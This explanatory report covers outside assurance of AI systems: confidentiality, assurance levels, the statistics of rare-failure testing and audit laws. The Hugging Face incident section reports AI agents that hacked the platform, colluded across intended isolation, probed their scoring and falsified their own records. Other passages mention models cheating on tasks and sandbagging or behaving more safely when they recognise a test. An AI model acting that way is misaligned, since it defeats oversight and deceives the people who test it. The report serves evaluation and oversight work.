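Companies reasonably worry that an assessor could leak their model or research. Most of the remedies come from other industries. Assessors can work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors. In mergers, buyers use "clean teams", small groups who see confidential material and stay out of decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest. A company can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it. A confidentiality agreement can make the auditors liable for leaks.

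The evaluator has to protect its test conversations too, so the contract should forbid the company from reading, keeping or training on them. The evaluator can also plant distinctive marker text in its tests to help detect later whether a model was trained on them.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer, may eventually let an evaluator run private tests on a private model without either party seeing the other's material. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

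The chatbot's complaint log contains messages from people in crisis. To protect their privacy, the evaluator could read the complaints on the company's premises, with names removed, and take away only its own grades and notes.

### Examining records, interviewing staff and running tests

It makes sense to start with the records, since they show whom to interview and what to test. To check the claim about complaints, the evaluator picks 40 complaints from the log at random and looks for a clinician's grade and date on each. The evaluator has to choose the sample because the company could pick only complaints with complete records. The evaluator also compares the log with app-store reviews and support emails to check for any complaints that were never logged.

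The evaluator can then use interviews to clarify what the records leave unclear. They might ask a complaints handler to go through the most recent case from start to finish, and ask the handler's manager the same questions separately. If the manager describes a five-day limit and the handler has never heard of it, the written procedure is poor evidence of how staff handle complaints. Staff may be more candid if the evaluator promises not to attribute remarks to them.

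To test the chatbot itself, the evaluator repeats some of the company's own tests and runs the 500 private conversations that the clause requires. It sends some of these conversations through ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise, to check that the public gets the same version. If the replies there are noticeably worse, that suggests the company supplied a more careful version for testing.

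### Four levels of assurance

At the higher of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | Taken on trust | What the auditor may conclude | Ready when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some safeguards switched off, a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | It found no evidence of a particular danger in this system | Already feasible |
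| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety records, samples of training data, staff in several teams | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | It reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release rules | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
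| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way around the checks | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Only AAL-1 has a track record, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among its first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their date for AAL-2 has passed, so a leading developer can reasonably ask for it now, though it may have to work out some procedures with its auditor. The 2027 dates look optimistic, given that the same paper calls AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods of the time.

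AAL-1, the lowest level, is estimated to cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain, but the difference in price will tempt companies to buy the lowest level and advertise the result as an "independent audit".

The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate fraud, so a clean AAL-1 report shouldn't do much to reassure people who suspect the company of lying.

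### Correcting facts and reaching a conclusion

Before publishing, the evaluator sends its draft to the company, which may correct errors and add evidence. Suppose the draft reports that four of the 40 complaints have no clinician's grade. The company finds one of the missing grades in another file, dated within the limit, and the evaluator changes the number to three. The company also asks the evaluator to replace "failed" with "identified room for improvement". The evaluator should refuse, because this would change the verdict without correcting a fact. If the evaluator recorded every requested change and its response, an outside reviewer could see whether the company had persuaded it to soften the report.

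A short public conclusion for the chatbot might read:

> **Scope.** The evaluator tested version 4.2, in English, for users in the United States, from March 1 to March 26, 2027. It did not assess other languages, the version for schools, or whether the suicide-safety clause is strict enough. **Findings.** (1) Version 4.2 passed the clause. In 500 conversations it never gave a method of suicide or a lethal dose. In three, it failed to ask about immediate danger or to give a crisis line, and the clause allows five such failures. (2) The evaluator found no sign that ordinary users get a different version. (3) The company does not grade every complaint within five days. Three of the 40 sampled complaints had no grade. **Confidence.** Confidence is limited. The evaluator ran the tests and chose the complaints itself, but it relied on the company's signed statement that the complaint log is complete.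 **Conditions.** Findings 1 and 2 apply only to this model with its current filters and standing instructions. The company must tell the evaluator before it changes any of them. **Expiry.** Findings 1 and 2 lapse on the day of any such change or on September 26, 2027, whichever comes first. **Recommendation.** The company should grade the three missing complaints and find out why its staff overlooked them.

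The word "safe" doesn't appear in any finding because none of the three claims the evaluator checked was that the chatbot is safe. The conclusion also reports the pass and the failure together, because if the company could publish finding 1 alone, parents wouldn't learn about the ungraded complaints.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a summary instead of the full report, as long as the auditor attests that the summary is fair.

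### Keeping the conclusion up to date

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company at a frequency that matches how fast it changes. An auditor might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and look at training, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the product's behaviour and settings for changes. They found, however, that most current assessments were one-off, and that companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to retest them.

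It is hard to decide which changes to a system should cancel a conclusion. Financial auditors have working rules for when an error is large enough to matter, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. The chatbot clause is the strictest, requiring a new test after every change. This would be very expensive for a company that adjusts its filters every week, but the company could release its changes monthly or keep teenagers on the tested version until the new one passes. Urgent repairs are harder to handle, because a company shouldn't leave a dangerous fault in place to keep a certificate. It should fix the fault, let the finding lapse and pay for the new test.

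The company also has a reason to stay quiet about small changes. The evaluator could guard against this by sending a few conversations through ordinary accounts each week and keeping a public page that shows whether the finding is still valid.

### Guidance from developers and researchers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the largest developers use outside assessors. Some assessors check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing how it designed them or assessing whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Others test the model with their own methods, which can include trying to break its safeguards. A third group supplies expertise the developer lacks, such as a biologist's knowledge of which laboratory steps are hardest. This is first-party work, not independent assurance. "We worked with outside experts" in a developer's report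 could refer to any of the three, so readers need to find out which the experts did.

The Forum acknowledges that each method has limits. Rerunning a test can expose scoring errors or show that a small change in wording alters the result, but it is expensive, and the assessor may not get the exact model or instructions. A reviewer who only reads documents learns how the developer meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform under attack.

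The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree about how much access assessors should have. The Forum would give them only the minimum information necessary, and it describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve them. Brundage and colleagues want access to be deep enough to satisfy outsiders, including people who distrust the company. The Forum's security concern is fair, since each additional person with access to a model's weights is another way they could leak. But an assessor who sees only what the developer thinks necessary won't discover a model version that nobody mentioned. "Minimum necessary" would be a reasonable rule if someone other than the developer settled disputes about what is necessary.

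OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a test's set-up should depend on the question being asked, such as how capable a model is at its best, how well a safeguard resists attack, or how two models compare. This applies particularly to the "harness", the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the conditions the same for both. To find out the most a model can do, it should use the best tools and a large budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). In one UK government test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the test stopped, so an evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model.

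OpenAI also wants reports to explain how evaluators checked for results that mean less than they seem to. METR's test of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

This is good advice, and it applies easily to the chatbot. For example, an evaluator who tests it with memory switched off can't make claims about users who have it switched on. The playbook is less useful for the claim about complaints, because it deals mainly with models and hardly at all with how a company is run. OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, meaning one test, from an assessment, which may also draw on documents and interviews. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex,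 its own coding agent. But OpenAI is one of the companies they test, so they should treat its preferred set-up as a starting point.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to cover the organisation as well as the model. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, present a prototype with four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
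- interview questions for each group, from leaders and developers to users and the people affected
- a scoring guide that describes what weaker and stronger practice look like at each stage
- a template for the final report, including recommendations

Researchers tried an assessment framework on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. The framework was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility in how they apply the framework, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

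This is still early evidence. The researchers carried out both trials themselves, so the results can't show whether other assessors would find the same problems, and neither tool is much like a consumer chatbot. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. Still, they offer some evidence, whereas earlier work they cite found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

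### An outside inquiry after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company investigated and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's 37-page account and the outsiders' 91-page analysis appeared on the same day in August.

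METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and could redact anything that wasn't already public.

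The investigators' access improved over three visits, and their findings improved with it:

| Visit | Agent records available | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | METR could not draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | METR worked out that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | METR discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

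On the second visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and tried to find the agents that had written them. They found only three of those agents in the records they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set of records, selected with a simple search that METR could understand and check. This time METR sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

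From that material, METR established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments. An earlier search of the smaller set had missed the falsification, so an inquiry that stopped after two visits would have left out one of the most worrying findings.

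The assessment had other limits in scope and access. METR couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. METR also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent a repeat. The agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, outside the agreed dates. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

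Many of the records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a weakness in the analysis, because the same model had made up about 5% of the agents involved. Its reviews tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and one failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have been able to tell. Checking at least a sample with another company's model would have been a sensible precaution.

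Some readers thought the inquiry was too limited to count as independent. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI could redact the report and that METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR had acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

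The criticism is fair, but the inquiry was still much better than having only OpenAI's account. METR was free to describe the terms of the work even if OpenAI objected, and it opened its report with a statement on whether any important redactions remained unexplained. Other assessors could easily adopt both protections. The findings are good evidence of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but they barely help establish whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

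METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The forum commenter goes further and wants legislation to make companies accept investigators with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Under either plan, investigators should be able to specify the records they need and come back for more. METR asked for broader data after its first visit, but OpenAI chose to continue with what it had already shared because collecting the rest would take much longer. METR received the fuller records only after it had shown how much was missing.

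## How much testing a safety claim needs

In the invented assessment, version 4.2 of the chatbot completed 500 conversations without describing a method of suicide or stating a lethal dose. Suppose the company wants to tell parents that these unsafe replies occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with users who express suicidal intent. The test is much too small to support that claim. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 61% chance of producing no unsafe replies in 500 conversations (0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times).

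All the chatbot's figures are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any test that counts rare failures.

### The rule of three

A clean result can't establish that the failure rate is zero, but an evaluator can use it to work out how high the rate could plausibly be:

1. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p.
2. If n conversations are independent, the chance that they all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ.
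3. The highest plausible rate is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
4. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

For small medical trials, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula used in step 3. The shortcut in step 4 is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations without complications, provided they had more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no trial participant has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

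| Clean, independent tests | 95% upper limit | Failures in a million conversations at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The company therefore needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, the chatbot would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time. The 0.1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the failure rate, since a chatbot that never fails would also pass every test. The result also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%, because that chance depends on what else the evaluator knows about the chatbot.

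"Fewer than 1 in 1,000" also sounds safer than it is. If the chatbot has a million such conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 unsafe replies. That volume is plausible, since ChatGPT is estimated to have more than a million such users a week.

The evaluator would need 300,000 clean conversations to bring the limit down to ten unsafe replies in a million. Grading them would take 100,000 hours in total if two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every conversation. Testing before release can't realistically rule out failures that rare, so the company also needs safeguards that don't depend on the model and a way to find failures after release.

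### When the test finds failures

Suppose the evaluator runs 3,000 conversations and finds two unsafe replies. The observed rate is 0.067%, but the upper limit is about 0.21%, or roughly 1 in 480. The test therefore doesn't support a claim by the company that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, although the claim may still be true.

That limit comes from a standard table for counts of rare events in the Particle Data Group's reference material for physicists (2026). The 95% upper limit on the expected number of events is 3.00 if none are observed, 4.74 if one is and 6.30 if two are. Dividing by the number of tests gives the limit on the rate, so two events in 3,000 tests give a limit of 6.30/3,000, or 0.21%.

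A test that allows no failures can reject a good product. A chatbot that fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations is ten times better than the company claims, but it would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 conversations. A larger test can allow a few failures and support the same claim.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
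|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. If it runs 3,000 tests, sees a failure, extends the test to 4,740 and then extends it again, the company gets three chances to pass, and the chance of wrongly passing the system is higher than 5%.

Retesting after a repair has a similar problem. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends identifying failures that are unacceptable at any rate, then fixing and retesting until they are gone. This is a sensible way to repair a product, but a clean final test is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the repairs did nothing, a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 94% chance of passing a 500-conversation test within three attempts. The test report should therefore list every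 attempt, and each retest should use new conversations.

The usual error bars are also unreliable when failures are rare. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for pass/fail scores as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. This formula works well for ordinary scores on large tests, but with no failures it gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the chatbot never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and one benchmark it examines has only 20. When failures are rare, even a few thousand questions may be too few, because the method needs a reasonable number of failures as well as many questions.

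Some statisticians object to relying on upper limits at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to worse decisions later, and that analysts should combine the new data with everything else they know. For example, an insurer that treated the 0.1% limit as the expected rate would charge for 1,000 unsafe replies per million, when the likely number might be far lower. The argument is a good one when insurers and others have to make a decision. In a public report, though, a company could use optimistic assumptions about its own product to get a better number. The evaluator should therefore publish the plain limit first, followed by any estimate that uses outside information and the assumptions behind it.

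### Correcting for graders' mistakes

The rule of three assumes that someone notices every failure. When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies when an AI grader reads 3,000 conversations and reports no unsafe replies.

Suppose the grader misses a fifth of unsafe replies, so the rate it can detect is 0.8 times the true rate. The clean test limits the detectable rate to 0.1%, so the limit on the true rate is 0.1%/0.8, or 0.125%. The evaluator would need 3,750 clean tests to bring the limit on the true rate down to 0.1%.

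A grader could realistically miss a fifth of unsafe replies, since the AI judges in the VERA-MH study missed roughly that share of the most harmful behaviour. The catch rate is also uncertain. If the grader catches 16 of 20 replies known to be unsafe, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, which would raise the limit to about 0.17%.

A random sample of a few hundred replies that the grader passed would probably contain no unsafe ones, so checking it would reveal little about what the grader misses. It would be better to mix in replies that clinicians have already judged unsafe, including subtle ones, and count how many the grader catches. False alarms are easier to check, because a clinician can read each reply that the grader flags.

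The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that an AI grader may share the biases of the system it tests. A grader built on the chatbot's own model might miss the chatbot's usual failures, so the evaluator should use a model from another developer or have people grade more of the replies. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) describes a Singapore-based assurance pilot in which human review and AI graders were the two most popular ways to evaluate results. Many participants said that AI graders needed extra controls.

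### Correcting for related tests

Evaluators who need 3,000 test conversations usually write perhaps 100 scenarios and produce 30 variants of each by changing the user's name, age or wording. If the chatbot handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so extra variants provide less information than new scenarios would. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that in the extreme case, where all the members of a group are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one.

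Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the sample size a study needs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For groups of 30 variants with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 29, or 3.9. The 3,000 tests then provide about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 0.39%.

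| What is true of the 3,000 clean tests | Equivalent independent, perfectly graded tests | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the grader misses nothing | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Independent, and the grader misses a fifth of failures | 2,400 | 0.125% |
| 100 scenarios with 30 variants each, and the grader misses nothing | About 770 | 0.39% |
| 100 scenarios with 30 variants each, and the grader misses a fifth of failures | About 615 | 0.49% |

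With both faults, a test that seemed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" supports only about 1 in 200.

A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. Most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, but Miller found more closely related questions in some AI tests. One test, MGSM, translates 250 school maths questions into ten languages. Treating each question's translations as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. If the chatbot's scenarios were that closely related, the limit would be about 0.9%. Miller's figures are for average scores, not rare failures, so they are only a rough guide.

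An evaluator also can't estimate the correlation between results from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) address this problem for US health surveys in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*. When a survey finds no cases, the effective sample size is undefined, so they use the full sample size and flag the result for statistical review. Without that review, their rule would give the chatbot a limit of 0.1%, which is too generous. The chatbot's evaluator should instead assume a correlation, state it and show how the limit changes if the assumption is wrong. The evaluator could base the assumption on the correlation for a more common failure in the same scenarios, such as leaving out the crisis line.

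Writing more scenarios helps much more than adding variants. With 100 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample can't exceed 1,000, so even a million variants couldn't bring the limit below 0.3%. Using 1,500 scenarios with three variants each, only 4,500 conversations in total, would support a limit of 0.1%, even with a grader that misses a fifth of failures.

Running the same conversation many times creates the same problem, and Miller warns against counting the repeated answers as independent. He also advises evaluators not to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, just to get steadier scores. Lowering the chatbot's temperature would mean testing a product that ordinary users don't get.

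### Problems that more tests don't fix

Even 300,000 conversations would establish the failure rate only for the kinds of conversation in the test. Suppose the user states an intention to die in 2,970 of the 3,000 test conversations and only hints at it in the other 30, and the chatbot passes them all. Passing just 30 conversations with hints is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% for conversations of that kind. If they make up a tenth of the million real conversations, they could include up to 9,500 unsafe replies.

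To avoid such gaps, the Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends listing the relevant topics, types of user and ways the system could fail before deciding how many tests to run on each. It also suggests comparing artificial conversations with real user logs. Ready-made tests seldom fit a particular product well enough. Participants in the AI Verify Foundation pilot mostly relied on test sets specific to their own use, and rarely used ready-made ones except to test content safety in products for the public.

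A test set full of difficult cases may produce a much higher failure rate than ordinary users would encounter. The evaluator should therefore report results for each kind of conversation and weight them by how common that kind is in ordinary use.

#### Leaked tests

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's AI safety institute, points out that developers can train on published test questions and also use them to generate similar training material. The paper concludes that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially, though evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

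Private questions also check the results of public ones. If the chatbot passes 500 published conversations but fails eight of 500 similar private ones, it has probably learned the published test. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

#### Updates after testing

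The limit applies only to the version the evaluator tested. After an update, the evaluator could run the same conversations on the old and new versions and compare the results one by one, which Miller recommends because it removes some of the noise. But a small difference in the number of rare failures is weak evidence of an improvement. If two equally safe versions each go through 3,000 conversations and fail twice in total, there is a one in four chance that both failures come from the old version.

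Monitoring after release is the only practical way to learn about very rare failures, because real use produces far more conversations than any test. But it depends on a good grader, and it finds failures only after they have reached users.

#### Determined users

A failure rate per conversation is a poor measure of the risk from someone who keeps trying. Suppose a user asks for a lethal dose in many different ways, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. After 100 attempts the user has about a 10% chance of having received an answer, and after 700 it's about 50%. The real chances could be higher, since people learn from refusals and share wording that works.

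ISED wants evaluators to say whether a result comes from one attempt at a question or hundreds. For misuse, the time and skill it took to break the safeguards are more informative than an average failure rate. If a company reported "no unsafe replies in 3,000 ordinary conversations", readers would learn almost nothing about how well its filters withstand deliberate attempts to get round them.

#### Models that recognise a test

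A model may behave differently when something in a conversation suggests a test. It could hide an ability and appear less capable, or take extra care and appear safer. According to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform during safety tests.

Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe replies in 0.5% of real conversations, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and never gives an unsafe reply in those. Its failure rate in testing would be 0.05%, and 3,000 tests would have about a 22% chance of finding no unsafe replies. Running more tests would measure the 0.05% more precisely but would not reveal the 0.5% rate in real conversations.

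Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They could also compare how the model behaves in obviously artificial conversations and in ones modelled closely on real logs. If it is noticeably safer in the artificial ones, those tests probably make it look safer than it is. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both kinds as tests.

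### What the network of AI institutes recommends

In July 2026, the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued joint guidance, *Best Practice*. It builds on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST opened for comment until March 31, 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring, mostly tests of what a model can do.

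Several of its recommendations bear directly on rare failures:

- **Sample size.** Evaluators should use power analysis, which calculates how large a test must be to detect an effect of a given size, and balance the answer against cost.
- **Choice of measure.** Average accuracy suits typical performance, while worst-case figures suit risk assessment.
- **Graders.** Evaluators should compare AI graders with human judgements on a representative sample, and consider using more than one.
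- **Uncertainty.** Every result should come with an interval or standard error.
- **Reading the transcripts.** People should read some of the conversations, especially failures and odd results, because averages can hide misunderstandings and faults in the test.
- **Test recognition.** If a model remarks that it may be in a test, the report should say so and discuss how this affects the result.

The advice on graders needs some adjustment for the chatbot because a representative sample will contain very few unsafe replies. The evaluator also has to add replies already known to be unsafe.

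The network also warns against adjusting a test and reporting the result on the same data, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and the rest for the final result, though it notes that a very large set needs a smaller share for adjustments. An evaluator that used 2,250 of its 3,000 conversations to refine the grader's instructions would have 750 left, and finding no failures in those would support a limit on the failure rate no lower than 0.4%. For rare failures, the evaluator should work out how large the final set must be before deciding how many items to use for adjustments.

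The guidance doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. Strictly speaking, that excludes a test of how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies. Much of the advice applies to such a test anyway, but an evaluator who followed all of it would still have to decide whether the result justified the company's claim.

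Singapore has tried to fill part of that gap with IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which includes guidance on how much testing different products need and what scores are good enough. When there is no agreed absolute threshold, the Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests comparing a system with its earlier versions, with people doing the same job or with similar products. That works for a chatbot's general helpfulness, but it's a poor way to decide how often a chatbot can be allowed to state a lethal dose, because every product in the comparison might be unsafe.

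The network's members listed five open questions in UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money, time and staff are short
- how much information to share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole systems as well as models

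Members have since published papers on three of these. For example, AISI says France's institute recommends first working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where those find something. This is reasonable for common faults but could be dangerous for rare ones, because a light test of 50 conversations would usually find nothing even if the chatbot failed in 1 conversation in 100.

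The July guidance leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize, and whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute adds that results for whole systems are hard to compare because they depend heavily on where and how people use each product.

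### A checklist for reading a test report

1. **What counts as a failure?** The company's public claim should use the same definition as the test. "No lethal doses" is a narrower claim than "no harmful replies".
2. **How many tests and failures were there?** If the report gives no upper limit, a reader can divide 3 by the number of clean tests, 4.74 if there was one failure, or 6.30 if there were two.
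3. **Did the evaluator fix the number of tests and the pass mark beforehand?** The report should also list earlier attempts and retests.
4. **How many separate scenarios were there?** A report that gives only the number of conversations may greatly overstate its evidence.
5. **How many known failures did the grader catch?** "We used an AI judge" isn't enough.
6. **Who do the test conversations represent?** A school should look for the number of tests that simulated teenagers, and work out the limit for those alone.
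7. **Could the developer have seen the questions?** If so, only results on new, private ones are worth much.
8. **Which version did the evaluator test?** The model, filters and settings should match what people use now.
9. **How hard did the testers try to cause a failure?** Results from ordinary conversations don't cover people who keep trying.
10. **Did the evaluator look for signs that the model recognised the test?** The report should explain how, because finding no such remarks is weak evidence.
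11. **How many failures would the limit allow in real use?** Multiplying the limit by the number of real conversations gives a figure that parents, insurers and regulators can judge more easily than a percentage.

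## Laws, buyers and insurers that call for an assessment

Most AI developers can still choose whether to hire an outside assessor. Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of frontier developers. The frontier laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's newer laws on AI auditors set rules for assessors but don't require any company to hire one.

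The table shows who could ask for an assessment as of December 2026.

| Source | Who it covers | What the assessor checks | When | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Every year from January 1, 2028 | Compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Every year, starting within a year of enactment | Compliance audit |
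| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Very large frontier developers | Whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation | At least every six months, once licensed assessors exist | Adequacy assessment |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | The developer and its models | Periodically, if enacted | Evaluation |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Not yet specified | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Unclear |
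| EU AI Act | Makers of some biometric systems and some regulated products | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly compliance |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards | Now | Evaluation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring software | Differences in results by sex, race and ethnicity | Every year since July 2023 | Measurement with no pass mark |
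| Buyers and insurers | Anyone who wants the contract or policy | Whatever the parties agree | Before signing or renewal | Either |

If the chatbot company licenses its model from another developer, none of the laws in the table is likely to require it to hire an assessor, but its customers and insurers could.

### Illinois's SB 315

SB 315's audit duty applies to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From January 1, 2028, the company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to comply with the audit duty.

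The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten topics the developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it uses third parties, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

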